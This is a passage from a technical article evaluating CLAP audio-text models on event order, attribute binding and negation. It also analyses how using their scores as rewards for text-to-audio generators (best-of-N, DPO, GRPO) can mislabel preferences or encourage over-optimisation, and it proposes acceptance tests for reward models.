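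| CompA-CLAP (both) | 40.7 | 35.6 | 33.9 | 44.3 | 22.5 | 15.1 |

The special training clearly helped with event order. The starting model accounts for more than half of the gain in text score over LAION-CLAP, but only about a quarter of the gain in audio score and a fifth of the gain in group score.

The hard negatives raised the audio score from 15.8% to 33.5% but the text score by only about four points, even though the loss adds wrong captions and no wrong recordings. The audio score depends on the size of the margins between right and wrong captions, so training that widens them can raise it even for items where the model already chose the right captions.

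The gain on attribute binding comes almost entirely from the starting model. Together, the two special stages added about two points to the text and audio scores and 0.4 points to the group score, or less than one item out of 200. Each stage on its own lowered the group score. These changes are well within the sampling error, so there is no good evidence that the special training improved binding.

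One reason may be that the built scenes mostly train the model on timing. In the published examples, the false captions for these scenes change which sounds follow or overlap each other, but none moves an attribute from one source to another. GPT-4's hard negatives include such swaps, but the model never compares them with a recording of the swapped scene.

### Where CompA-CLAP still fails

Even on event order, CompA-CLAP matches all the recordings and captions in only about a third of the items. Its results also vary greatly with the sounds involved:

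| Sounds in the order items | Group score |
|---|---|
| Human speech and bells | 68.1% |
| A woman speaking and music | 58.2% |
| Tools and construction | 8.1% |
| Video game sounds and a plop | 6.2% |
| An eruption and a stream | 5.2% |

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low scores to similar sounds, such as those of tools and construction, and to sounds rare in AudioSet, such as plops and eruptions. A model can't put two events in order if it doesn't recognise them. Some of these groups may also contain very few items, because the 400 items cover many kinds of sound.

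The training data may overlap with the test data. CompA-order's recordings, the first-stage captions and the second-stage snippets all come from the same time-stamped part of AudioSet. Ghosh and colleagues describe no step that removes the test clips from the training data. If the test clips stayed in, the starting model would have benefited too, since it trained on the same AudioSet captions. Repeating the test with recordings from another source would show how much any overlap matters.

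### TeminAL: a cheaper method in two stages

Sinha, Migozzi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Audio–Language Models through Self–Supervised Post–Training with Text–Audio Pairs*, describe a much smaller retraining method called TeminAL. It updates 17.9 million parameters, less than a tenth of the model, and took 14 hours on one graphics card. (They call the resulting model T-CLAP as well, but it is unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' model.)

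In the first stage, the model learns to tell one sound from two. It trains on 4,900 pairs, with captions such as "single sound of" one class or "combined sound of" two classes. Ordinary CLAP is poor at recognising two sounds at once. When the researchers joined two ESC-50 sounds and compared the result with all 50 class names, the two correct names ranked highest in only 9.6% of cases. After both stages of training, this rose to 46.8%.

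The second stage teaches timing. ESC-50's 50 classes form 2,450 ordered pairs, and each pair appears with "before", "after" and "while", for a total of 7,350 training examples. A batch contains recordings in the original order, in the reverse order and overlaid, together with captions for all three. For a recording $a$ with the caption $t$, the basic loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{a\cdot t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{a\cdot t'}+C_{\text{reversed}}+C_{\text{overlaid}}}$$

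The sum covers captions for recordings in the original order. The two $C$ terms add captions for the reversed and overlaid versions, and weights of 0 or 1 switch these terms off or on. A matching loss compares each caption with different recordings, so reversed recordings also serve as hard negatives. T-CLAP and CompA-CLAP have no equivalent.

### What the three-option test shows

Sinha and colleagues tested timing by giving the model three captions for a recording: "A before B", "B before A" and "A while B". The table shows the percentage of times the model chose the correct caption.

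| | Sounds in sequence | Overlapping sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| CLAP | 33.3 | 34.3 |
| LAION-CLAP | 34.9 | 34.6 |
| CompA-CLAP | 54.5 | 49.9 |
| TeminAL, second stage only | 51.3 | 22.8 |
| TeminAL, both stages | 54.6 | 56.8 |
| TeminAL, both stages, $C$ terms off | 34.2 | 33.1 |

The last two rows differ only in the loss. Without the $C$ terms, the model scores at chance on timing, even though it trained on the same recordings. This agrees with the SynCaps result that accurate captions are not enough without a loss that compares them with altered ones.

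But 54.6% for sounds in sequence is weaker than it looks, because a model that always rejected "while" for these recordings and then guessed between the two orders would score 50%. If TeminAL's model never chose "while" for them, it would be right about order only 54.6% of the time. If it chose "while" for 30% of them, it would be right in 78% of the remaining cases. A confusion matrix would distinguish these possibilities. The version with only the second stage scores 51.3% on sequences but 22.8% on overlaps, as one might expect from a model that seldom chooses "while" and mostly guesses the order.

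Sinha and colleagues describe the test as zero-shot, meaning that the model hasn't trained on the classes in it. However, all 2,450 ordered pairs of classes appear in training, and the test captions have the same format as the training captions. CompA-CLAP's score is more impressive because it does equally well on sequences without having trained on these pairs or captions. Its score is also some of the little evidence on how a retrained CLAP performs on another group's order test, although the same doubt about guessing applies.

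The retrained models do poorly on new wording, and only a little of what they learned about "while" carries over to "simultaneous". On captions of the form "Simultaneous sound of A and B", TeminAL's model scored 18.3% and CompA-CLAP scored 18.2%, compared with 0% for ordinary CLAP. Each model had to find two correct captions among 50, with half credit for finding one, so guessing would earn about 4%.

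A similar test for order uses captions such as "The first sound is A" and "The second sound is B". Its published scores are hard to interpret. Sinha and colleagues describe four captions, two of them correct, with half credit for finding only one. Guessing would then earn 50% on average, but every model scored below 37%, and one scored 3%. The test probably offered more options than the description mentions.

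### Does retraining teach the meaning of "after"?

The retrained models may still rely on the order in which a caption mentions sounds. T-CLAP's captions for joined clips use "followed by" and "and then", which both put the earlier sound first. TeminAL trains with "after" but reports results for "before" and "while". All six published examples from CompA-order also mention the earlier sound first, including those with "succeeded by", "preceding" and "prior to".

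A model could do well on all these items with that rule alone. It would still improve on ordinary CLAP, because the rule requires some sensitivity to order in the audio, but it would misread "after".

Ghosh and colleagues mention that CompA-CLAP does worse with prepositions not seen in training, but give no figures. Results for each preposition would show whether the problem is unfamiliar wording or the order of mention. If "subsequent to" fails but "after" works, the model needs more varied captions. If both fail while "prior to" works, it has probably learned to rely on order of mention.

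The best evidence that training can overcome the shortcut is Oncescu and colleagues' loss, which made their model sensitive to reversing order words such as "before" and "after", as well as to swapping the sounds. Similar rewordings could improve T-CLAP's recipe. Each clip would get two true captions, one with "before" and one with "after", and a false version of each.

### What happens to ordinary retrieval

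A model that handles order but fails to find ordinary sounds would be a poor replacement for CLAP. The table compares each model's scores before and after retraining, in per cent.

| | T-CLAP | CompA-CLAP | TeminAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps, text-to-audio R@1 | 34.2 → 39.7 | 35.9 → 36.1 | 34.6 → 37.5 |
| Clotho, text-to-audio R@1 | 15.3 → 17.3 | 17.0 → 16.8 | 16.7 → 16.4 |
| Clotho, audio-to-text R@10 | 60.0 → 57.4 | 67.8 → 67.6 | 58.7 → 66.4 |
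| ESC-50 classification | 91.0 → 96.5 | 90.2 → 89.1 | 81.2 → 75.1 |

CompA-CLAP gives the clearest picture. Its scores barely change, so the two special stages seem to have done little harm to ordinary use.

T-CLAP's gains can't be credited to its order training, because the additional data could have raised retrieval scores while hiding a drop caused by the new objective. Its ESC-50 result also benefits from the 50,000 training clips made from ESC-50 sounds. On Clotho, its audio-to-text results got worse in two of three measures, with R@5 falling from 51.2% to 44.9%. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because most of their training clips last ten seconds, while Clotho's are longer and contain more complex scenes.

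TeminAL's score on ESC-50 fell six points, even though the model trained on sounds from the same collection. Its large gain in audio-to-text retrieval is surprising for a model retrained on about 12,000 examples made from 50 kinds of sound. The gain needs replication before anyone relies on it.

### Captions tied to a stretch of sound

Another approach is to keep the time axis in the audio representation. The model trained on *TACOS* produces one vector for about every 20 milliseconds of sound. Each of these frames learns to match the caption for its part of the recording:

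$$-\log\frac{e^{A_t\cdot d^{+}/\tau}}{e^{A_t\cdot d^{+}/\tau}+\sum_{d^-}e^{A_t\cdot d^{-}/\tau}}$$

$A_t$ is the frame's vector, $d^{+}$ is the vector of its caption, and the wrong captions $d^{-}$ all come from other recordings. In a recording of a dog followed by a man, this loss does not penalise the dog's frames for also matching the caption about the man. The model can learn the difference from other recordings, where the two sounds occur separately, but the loss does not directly train it to tell which of the two events in this recording is happening in a given frame.

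The timed captions took a lot of work to collect, with 337 students each annotating about 40 clips and marking when each sound started and stopped. The effort was worthwhile for sound detection. Training with ordinary whole-clip captions from the same collection raised a standard score for finding described events at the right time from 4.6 to 12.4, and training with the timed captions raised it to 18.0. A fully supervised detector, with far more timed labels, reached 54.3.

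*TACOS* reports no test of event order, so there is no evidence that its model would score a correct caption higher than a reversed one. Its data could still help train a model to notice order. For each clip, the dataset includes a summary that a language model wrote from the separate captions. A program could use the timestamps to check the order of events in each summary and then to generate a reversed version.

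### Reading the prompt and the recording together

Standard CLAP encodes the recording without using the text. *Text-Prompted CLAP* (Li, Doddipatla and Woodland, 2026) adds a small module that lets the audio representation depend on a prompt.

The audio encoder produces a sequence of vectors for parts of the recording, and the text encoder produces one for each token of the prompt. The added module uses cross-attention to combine each audio vector with information from the prompt vectors most relevant to it. It then pools the results into a single vector. The model answers a multiple-choice question by comparing this vector with the vectors of the possible answers.

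Li and colleagues trained the module on 310,000 question-and-answer pairs about sounds and music. They also trained a control model on the same data without the module, so the module's effect can be separated from that of the extra data. On the sound questions in MMAU, a test for audio language models, the original CLAP answered 58.9% correctly, the control 64.6% and the full model 71.5%. The data and the module each contributed about six or seven points. On the music questions, the scores were 46.4%, 53.0% and 56.0%, so most of the gain came from the data.

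This design could suit event order. The answers to "Which sound comes first?" might be "a dog" and "a man", which name different sounds, so the text encoder would no longer have to give clearly different vectors to two arrangements of the same words. However, Li and colleagues report no separate results for order, so it is unknown whether the module can judge it.

The ordinary retrieval results don't measure the module's effect either, because the retrieval tests use the separate encoders and bypass the module. A search tool that used the module would have to process every recording, or at least every shortlisted one, again for each new query. This extra processing matters less when scoring one generated clip against its own prompt.

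### A fairer comparison of the recipes

Li and colleagues' control run is a good model for testing the other methods. A developer could start with one CLAP model and train four versions for the same number of steps:

| Version | Training material | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary recordings and captions | More training |
| B | A, plus recordings of ordered events with true captions | Examples of order |
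| C | B, plus reversed captions in the loss | A comparison between captions |
| D | C, plus recordings with the events reversed | A comparison between recordings |

Comparing B with C would separate the effect of the reversed captions from that of extra data. The difference between C and D would show whether captions alone are enough, which matters because the losses of T-CLAP and CompA-CLAP don't include reversed recordings.

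The test should use recordings from a source that none of the versions trained on, and sounds that the starting model already recognises when each is played alone. People should write all the captions, including some with "after", and each item should have two recordings. If D's audio score is well above C's, developers will need to collect or build reversed recordings, because writing more captions for existing clips won't be enough.

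## What happens when a generator is trained on the score

Developers of text-to-audio generators use CLAP scores both to choose among a generator's outputs and to train it. In both cases, they use the score to compare recordings for a fixed prompt. CLAP models do worse at this comparison, which the audio score measures, than at choosing captions.

### Ranking, preference pairs and reinforcement learning

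The simplest use of the score is best-of-N selection, in which the generator makes N recordings for a prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest CLAP score. In *TangoFlux*, Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024) tried this with their generator of the same name. Going from one recording to fifteen raised the average CLAP score from 0.480 to 0.502, measured with a different LAION-CLAP checkpoint from the one used for selection.

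They also compared the sound labels that an automatic tagger gave to generated and real recordings. The KL divergence between them (lower is better) fell from 1.15 to 1.11, which suggests that selection favours recordings with the right sounds. But the tagger labels each clip as a whole, so swapping the order of two events would barely change the divergence.

The second use is to label preference pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a generator on pairs of recordings for the same prompt, a winner and a loser, and makes it more likely to produce recordings like the winner. In *Tango 2*, Majumder, Hung and colleagues (2024) built a collection of such pairs called Audio-alpaca. For some prompts, they generated four recordings and labelled the one with the highest CLAP score the winner and the other three losers.

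In prompts containing words such as "before" or "then", GPT-4 changed the order of events, or added or removed an event. The audio generated from the original prompt became the winner and the audio from the altered prompt became the loser, but only if CLAP gave the first a higher score. The information about order in these pairs comes from the prompts, and CLAP only filters the pairs.

TangoFlux uses CLAP to label its preference pairs. In each training round, the current generator makes five recordings for each of 20,000 prompts, and the recordings with the highest and lowest CLAP scores become the winner and loser. Hung and colleagues call this CLAP-ranked preference optimisation (CRPO) and ran five rounds. When they reused the first round's pairs instead of making new ones, the CLAP score fell after the second round and the KL divergence got worse. They suggest that the generator had over-optimised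 the reward, meaning that it had learned to exploit the score's flaws.

Later systems often combine CLAP with other rewards. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) uses it to measure how well generated music fits the prompt, alongside a separate score for production quality. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) applies CRPO as the last of several training stages, where it raised the CLAP score only from 0.283 to 0.285.

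The third use is reinforcement learning, in which the generator makes recordings during training and the reward determines how strongly to encourage or discourage each one. Two groups used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each recording with others for the same prompt. *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to train TangoFlux further. *Resonate* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a new generator and compared a CLAP reward with one from an audio language model.

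### How often the reward picks the right recording

LAION-CLAP's audio score on attribute binding is 6.5%. That score requires two correct choices per item, while a preference pair requires only one, so the 6.5% does not mean that a reward based on LAION-CLAP would be wrong 93.5% of the time.

For an item with two recordings and two captions, let $A$ be the share of items in which the model makes both choices correctly, which is the audio score, and $B$ the share in which it gets both wrong. In the remaining items, one choice is right and one is wrong. The accuracy $p$ over single choices is therefore

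$$p = A + \frac{1-A-B}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2p-1 = A-B$$

The quantity $2p-1$ is the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones. It can't exceed the audio score, because $B$ can't be negative. LAION-CLAP therefore chose the right recording at most 53.25% of the time on the binding items.

Yuan and colleagues tested event order directly, using spliced clips. LAION-CLAP chose the right recording for a caption 53.2% of the time, and the retrained T-CLAP did so 72.0% of the time.

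### Order: how wrong labels cancel right ones

The DPO loss shows what these accuracies mean for training. For one pair, the version that Hung and colleagues adapted to their generator is

$$L = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad z = \beta\left[(\ell_l - \ell_l^{\text{ref}}) - (\ell_w - \ell_w^{\text{ref}})\right]$$

Here $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the generator's errors when it predicts how to turn noise into the winner and the loser. The superscript "ref" marks the same errors for a copy of the generator frozen before training, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls when the generator improves on the frozen copy more for the winner than for the loser.

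Swapping the winner and the loser reverses the sign of $z$. At the start of training $z$ is zero, so a wrong label produces an update of the same size as the correct label would, but in the opposite direction. If a fraction $p$ of the labels is correct, the average update is $2p-1$ times what it would be with perfect labels.

| | LAION-CLAP | T-CLAP |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels in 1,000 pairs | 532 | 720 |
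| Wrong labels | 468 | 280 |
| Signal, $2p-1$ | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Pairs needed for the signal to be twice the random variation | about 970 | about 17 |

The calculation covers only pairs in which one recording has the right order and the other has the wrong one. The generator can't learn anything about order from a pair in which both orders are right or both are wrong.

With 20,000 pairs per round, even 0.06 might be enough for a generator to learn something, but label noise limits how much. The average loss is lowest where $\sigma(z) = p$, which gives $z = 0.13$ for LAION-CLAP and 0.94 for T-CLAP. More pairs bring training closer to that point but not beyond it.

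The 0.06 is also uncertain because Yuan and colleagues give no margin of error for LAION-CLAP, whose true accuracy could be 50%. In that case, its labels would carry no information about order, however many pairs a developer collected. In the same test, MS-CLAP chose correctly only 44.1% of the time, a signal of −0.12. If that figure is reliable, pairs labelled by MS-CLAP would train the generator to reverse the order.

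| Signal about a property | Right labels | Effect of more pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 50% | Random pushes cancel out, and nothing is learned |
| Noisy | Above 50% | The generator slowly learns the right preference |
| Reversed | Below 50% | The generator learns the wrong preference more firmly |

A developer who mistakes a missing signal for a noisy one will waste computing time on more pairs. If the signal is reversed, training on more pairs will make the generator worse. Nobody appears to have measured how often CLAP picks the recording with the right number of events, so it is unknown which row applies to counts.

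Real outputs are probably harder to label than Yuan and colleagues' clips, because a generator's outputs for one prompt also differ in background noise, in how clear each sound is and in whether each sound is present. These differences can easily outweigh a slight sensitivity to order and bring $p$ closer to 50%.

The pairs that Majumder and colleagues made from altered prompts can carry a much stronger signal. Suppose the alteration reverses two events, and the generator follows the order in any prompt with probability $g$. The winner has the right order and the loser the wrong one with probability $g^2$, and the opposite happens with probability $(1-g)^2$. The signal is the difference, $2g-1$, so a generator that follows the order three quarters of the time gives a signal of 0.5 before any filtering. A filter that can't detect order discards some pairs but adds no information about order.

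### Negation: a reward for faint thunder

When a prompt excludes a sound, the score can reward a generator for including it. In Kuan and Lee's test, LAION-CLAP on average scored a recording with the excluded sound slightly higher than one with a filler sound in its place. But this result may not apply to training, because a generator prompted with "rain without thunder" may produce only rain, with no filler.

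The additive scorer can illustrate that case. Let rain, thunder and wind be three directions at right angles, and let a recording's vector be the sum of the directions of its sounds, weighted by their strength. Assume the text encoder gives "rain without thunder" full weight for rain and 0.25 for thunder. The 0.25 is invented, but its positive sign follows Kuan and Lee's finding that a denied sound acts like a weak mention.

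| Recording | Score for "rain without thunder" |
|---|---|
| Rain with thunder a quarter as strong | 1.00 |
| Rain alone | 0.97 |
| Rain with equally strong thunder | 0.86 |
| Rain with equally strong wind | 0.69 |

Thunder scores higher than wind, as in Kuan and Lee's test. A full thunderstorm scores lower than plain rain because the extra sound dilutes the match with "rain", but rain with faint thunder scores highest. In this model, the best recording always contains thunder in the same proportion as the query's vector, so the generator can raise its score by adding some thunder whenever thunder has a positive weight in the query. Above a weight of about 0.41, even the full thunderstorm scores higher than plain rain.

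Best-of-N selection makes the error more common as N grows. Suppose one output in ten contains the faint thunder, the rest are plain rain, and nothing else affects the score. Then the selected output contains thunder 10% of the time when N is 1, 41% when N is 5 and 79% when N is 15. Preference pairs would have the same bias, because the output with thunder would win whenever a prompt produced both kinds.

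The reversed preference has been observed in CLAP models, but its effect on a generator is a prediction. No published experiment appears to have counted how often a generator produces sounds the prompt excludes, before and after training on a CLAP score. In a real system, other differences between the recordings would weaken the effect, and prompts with negation may be rare in the training set.

### Eight recordings that all contain the right sounds

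GRPO adds a problem of its own, because it rescales the rewards. Li and colleagues make a group of 24 recordings for each prompt and compute an advantage for each one:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

$R_i$ is the reward of recording $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. Training makes recordings like that one more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

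Suppose a generator produces eight clips for the prompt "a dog barks, then a man speaks". The dog and the man are both clear in all eight, but only four clips have them in the right order. The scorer can't detect order, so its scores differ only because of details such as background hiss.

| Recording | Order | CLAP score | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.452 | +0.002 | +1.07 |
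| 2 | Wrong | 0.449 | −0.001 | −0.53 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0.453 | +0.003 | +1.60 |
| 4 | Right | 0.450 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Right | 0.447 | −0.003 | −1.60 |
| 6 | Wrong | 0.448 | −0.002 | −1.07 |
| 7 | Right | 0.451 | +0.001 | +0.53 |
| 8 | Wrong | 0.450 | 0 | 0 |

The scores have a mean of 0.450 and a standard deviation of 0.0019. Dividing by such a small standard deviation turns a difference of 0.003 from the mean into an advantage of 1.60. Training most strongly encourages a recording with the events in the wrong order and most strongly discourages one with them in the right order.

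The advantages would be the same if every difference were a hundred times larger because some recordings lacked the dog. The formula gives equal weight to groups where CLAP has detected a missing sound and groups where it has detected nothing relevant. As training succeeds and more recordings contain all the right sounds, a growing share of the updates comes from groups where CLAP has detected nothing relevant.

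The effect on the generator depends on what causes the small differences. If they are random, they cancel out over many prompts and only slow training. If they have a consistent cause, such as slightly higher scores for a certain kind of background, the generator will learn to produce whatever raises the score, whether or not listeners like the result. GRPO usually penalizes moving away from the original generator, as Li and colleagues' version does. This limits how far the generator drifts but doesn't correct the direction.

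All of this follows from the formula and an assumed set of scores. The scores that a training run already computes would be enough to measure how often real groups look like this one.

### What happened to trained generators

The table compares generators before and after three training runs in which CLAP supplied the reward or the labels.

| Generator and training | CLAP score | Other measures |
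|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux, five rounds of CRPO (Hung and colleagues) | 0.431 → 0.480 | KL 1.22 → 1.15, Fréchet distance 80.2 → 75.1 |
| TangoFlux, GRPO with CLAP alone (Gu and colleagues) | 0.546 → 0.565 | KL 1.03 → 1.06, Fréchet distance 161.9 → 171.8 |
| Resonate, GRPO with CLAP alone (Li and colleagues) | 0.458 → 0.479 | Audio language model's rating 0.651 → 0.711 |

For Fréchet distance, as for KL, lower is better. In Gu and colleagues' run, the CLAP reward went up while both other measures got worse, as one would expect if the generator had learned something the score rewards but real recordings lack. But the CLAP score rose by less than the reported margin of ±0.03, so the evidence for over-optimisation is suggestive at best. Combining CLAP with rewards based on the other two measures avoided the damage.

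None of these measures isolates order, absence or number. Hung and colleagues report separate results for prompts with several events, on which the CLAP score rose from 0.438 to 0.488. They conclude that TangoFlux captures the details of such prompts and the relationships between events, but a CLAP score can't support the claim about relationships. Listeners rated TangoFlux as more relevant to the prompt than three other generators. They didn't rate the untrained version of TangoFlux, so the ratings don't show what the CLAP reward contributed.

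Li and colleagues come closer, because their test prompts include sequences and they used an audio language model to judge the results. They asked the model whether each recording contains the sound events described in the prompt, so it could answer "yes" even when the events occur in the wrong order. The published average combines all types of prompt.

Only Wang and colleagues report a score for event order before and after training. They trained the generator Make-an-Audio 2 using DPO on either Audio-alpaca or their own preference pairs, which they ranked partly by event order. Their order score runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. Their event score is the lowest CLAP similarity between any described event and the part of the recording extracted for it.

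| | Event score, short prompts | Order score, short prompts | Order score, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.1 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| DPO on Audio-alpaca | 44.4 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| DPO on pairs ranked partly by order | 49.6 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

If every pair of events is in either the right or the wrong order, a score of 0.53 means about 77% of pairs are right, and 0.03 means about 52%. Audio-alpaca improved the event score but barely changed the order score. This is loosely consistent with a reward that is insensitive to order, though some of Audio-alpaca's pairs do carry information about order, and a change of 0.02 may be noise. Training on Wang and colleagues' own pairs with a simpler method lowered the order score on short prompts from 0.53 to 0.51.

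On the 100 long prompts, however, human listeners preferred the order of events from the generator trained with DPO on Audio-alpaca to the original generator's in 64% of cases. For the generator trained on Wang and colleagues' pairs, the figure was 62%. With two annotators and 100 prompts, the difference between these figures is too small to be meaningful, but both suggest an improvement over the original generator.

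The altered prompts in Audio-alpaca may have improved the generator's ordering of events in ways the automatic score didn't detect. Or listeners may have preferred the order because more of the events were audible. They also preferred the Audio-alpaca version for the presence of events, in 65% of cases, and order is hard to judge when events are missing. Either way, these results don't show that training on a CLAP score alone can teach a generator event order.

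### Can the base model take care of order?

A developer could reply that the reward doesn't have to measure every property of the audio. Generators often leave out sounds, and training on a score that detects missing sounds can correct that, while the generator keeps whatever ability to order sounds it learned in its original training.

The first half of this argument has good support. When Wang and colleagues added a random extra event to true captions, CLAP scored the original higher 77.5% of the time on AudioCaps and 86.4% on Clotho, compared with 49.6% when they reversed the order of events in two-event captions. The test compares captions, so it may overstate how well CLAP compares recordings. But the Resonate results also support the argument, and they come from a trained generator. When Li and colleagues used CLAP as the only reward, the audio language model's rating improved about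 70% as much as when they used an audio language model as the reward.

The second half is plausible because the generator doesn't have to share CLAP's weakness. Tango 2, TangoFlux and Resonate all encode their prompts with the language model FLAN-T5, so they can learn the order of events from captioned recordings even if the reward can't detect it. On short prompts, the order score in Wang and colleagues' test was no lower after training on Audio-alpaca.

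But a reward that doesn't measure order doesn't preserve it either. If a recording with both sounds playing throughout scores higher than a clean sequence, training will favour it, and only the penalty for moving away from the original generator will counteract this. The argument also depends on the base model being good at order to begin with. Make-an-Audio 2 was close to chance on long prompts, so leaving order to the base model would mean accepting that failure.

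The reply doesn't work for negation. A generator that correctly leaves out the thunder can lose that ability if training rewards it for adding thunder. A developer who wants to use CLAP to check that sounds are present should therefore remove negated phrases from the text that CLAP scores, and give the full prompt only to the generator. As in a search, removing the negated phrase doesn't directly penalise the unwanted sound.

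## Choosing and checking a reward that notices structure

A generator can't learn event order or counts from a reward that ignores them, and a reward that gives higher scores to sounds the prompt excludes can make the generator worse. Before training starts, a developer can use a few hundred recordings and some human labelling to find out what a candidate reward detects.

### An acceptance test

1. List the structures in the training prompts. Count the prompts that state an order, a number or an exclusion, or that give different qualities to different sources. If a structure is rare, dropping those prompts may be cheaper than finding a reward that handles it.
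2. Make pairs of recordings that differ only in one structure, write a prompt for each recording, and compute the reward for all four combinations.
3. Set a pass mark for each structure separately, because an average could hide a complete failure on negation.
4. Repeat the test on recordings made by the generator itself.

The check should measure how often the right recording scores higher for a given prompt, since training compares recordings in the same way. It needs both prompts because a reward that always gave recordings with thunder a lower score would get every choice right for "rain without thunder" and every choice wrong for "rain with thunder".

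The test should also include silence. *Can Large Audio-Language Models Truly Hear?* (Kuan and Lee, 2024) gave audio language models silent input, and the models still described sounds, such as a car door closing. A reward built on such a model could give credit for a dog that isn't in the audio.

The pass mark is a matter of judgement, but 75% is a reasonable minimum. If the reward chooses correctly in a share $p$ of cases, the training signal is $2p-1$, so 75% gives half the signal of perfect labels. With 200 pairs of recordings, the sampling error is about ±6 points, so a developer needs a score of about 81% to be confident that the true rate is at least 75%. If the result is clearly below 50%, the developer should remove that kind of phrase from the text that the reward scores.

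Generated clips are a harder test than edited recordings because they also differ in noise, clarity and missing sounds. People have to label them, and only pairs with one right and one wrong clip are useful. If the generator gets the order right three quarters of the time, 37.5% of random pairs will be useful, so about 530 prompts with two clips each would yield 200 useful pairs.

*Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following* (Kuan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller check of this kind, in which three annotators labelled 150 generated clips. An audio language model agreed with them on 89.8% of judgements about whether a sound was present, and on 93.5% of judgements about order for clips that contained all the sounds. Such figures can look high because most clips are correct, so testers should also calculate agreement for the incorrect clips alone.

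The check needs repeating during training, because the generator's outputs change. In *CoTTAGE*, Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026) warn that optimising a generator directly against an automatic metric may cause over-fitting, and they recommend periodic human evaluation. Li and colleagues took a cheaper precaution when they trained Resonate, using Qwen2.5-Omni for the reward and a newer model, Qwen3-Omni, for evaluation. This doesn't replace human listeners, though, because models from the same family may make the same mistakes.

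### Keeping CLAP and changing the text

A retrained CLAP takes no more compute to run than the original. T-CLAP, trained partly on reversed captions, chose the right recording for 72.0% of captions on its own order test, slightly below the suggested pass mark. CompA-CLAP, trained on hard negatives and constructed scenes, has an audio score of 22.5% on attribute binding. This means at most 61% of its single choices can be right, so it can't pass on binding.

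Another option is to split the prompt so that CLAP never has to interpret its structure. The developer scores each required sound separately and subtracts a penalty for forbidden ones:

$$R(a) = \min_i \tilde{s}(r_i,a) - \lambda \max\left(0,\ \max_j \tilde{s}(f_j,a) - \theta\right)$$

Here $r_i$ are the required sounds and $f_j$ the forbidden ones. $\tilde{s}$ is the CLAP score minus that text's average over a fixed set of recordings, which makes scores for different texts easier to compare. Taking the lowest score among the required sounds prevents a very clear dog sound from making up for a missing car sound. The threshold $\theta$ stops the penalty once the forbidden sound is effectively absent. Without it, the generator could keep raising its reward by making the audio less like speech even after all the speech was gone.

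This method removes the negation from the text altogether, rather than subtracting the negated concept inside the embedding. The developer can use the test pairs to choose $\lambda$, raising it until recordings with the forbidden sound reliably get the lower score in their pair, but stopping before recordings that lack a required sound start to get the higher one.

Splitting the prompt doesn't help with order or counts, and it may not improve agreement with listeners. Lin and colleagues compared CLAP with ELSA, a metric that combines overall similarity with separate scores for each event. ELSA's correlation with human relevance ratings was lower than CLAP's on two datasets (0.398 against 0.472, and 0.375 against 0.437) and about the same or slightly higher on the other two. But those ratings cover all kinds of mismatch, so ELSA could still be better at detecting missing sounds.

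### Detecting events and applying a rule

A sound event detector returns a list of sounds with their start and end times. A program can then check that list against the prompt, for example by requiring exactly two barks, both of which end before the car starts. When a clip fails, it's possible to see which requirement it missed. The rule itself compares times, so it distinguishes "before" from "after".

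The reward's accuracy then depends on the detector's. Suppose the detector finds each bark with a probability of 0.9, independently, and never reports a bark that isn't there. It counts two barks correctly 81% of the time and mistakes three barks for two 24% of the time. If the prompt asks for two barks and the detector checks a clip with two and a clip with three, only the right clip passes in 61% of cases and only the wrong one in 5%. In the remaining 34%, both pass or both fail. A developer who discards those ties labels about 93% of the remaining pairs correctly, so an imperfect detector can still produce good training pairs.

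Real errors won't be this independent, because a generator that blurs one bark into the next will cause the same mistake repeatedly. Wang and colleagues' method, which separates the events and compares their start times, often failed with three events. A developer should therefore test the detector and the rule together, on the sounds the prompts mention.

### AQAScore: one question and two probabilities

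*AQAScore*, published in January 2026, uses an audio language model instead of comparing vectors. It puts the whole prompt into a fixed question, which asks whether the audio contains "the sound events described by the text", and tells the model to answer yes or no. The score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers:

$$\text{AQAScore}(a,t) = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

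If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60, "No" has 0.20 and other words share the rest, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. This score preserves differences that a written answer would hide, since the model would write "Yes" at both 0.75 and 0.95.

The table compares three ways of scoring generated audio. The first two columns give the correlation with listeners' relevance ratings in the RELATE and PAM datasets. The other columns give the percentage of pairs in which the method gave the higher score to the clip people preferred. The Baton dataset has prompts with two or three sounds.

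| | RELATE ratings | PAM ratings | RELATE pairs | Baton pairs, two sounds | Baton pairs, three sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQAScore with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.544 | 0.518 | 77.6 | 71.0 | 67.8 |
| Best of five LAION-CLAP checkpoints | 0.448 | 0.472 | 76.0 | 69.0 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, written rating or choice | 0.435 | 0.450 | 61.0 | 55.8 | 54.3 |

AQAScore is barely ahead of CLAP on the RELATE pairs and the two-sound Baton pairs. The comparison slightly favours CLAP, because the best CLAP checkpoint differs from column to column. The larger gap is between the first and last rows, which use the same language model. Asking the model to write a rating or a choice loses much of the information in its probabilities.

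CompA shows a much clearer advantage over CLAP. The table gives scores in per cent and includes the corrected chance level for the group score on order.

| | Order: text | Order: audio | Order: group | Binding: text | Binding: audio | Binding: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.6 | 91.2 | 87.4 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 79.8 |
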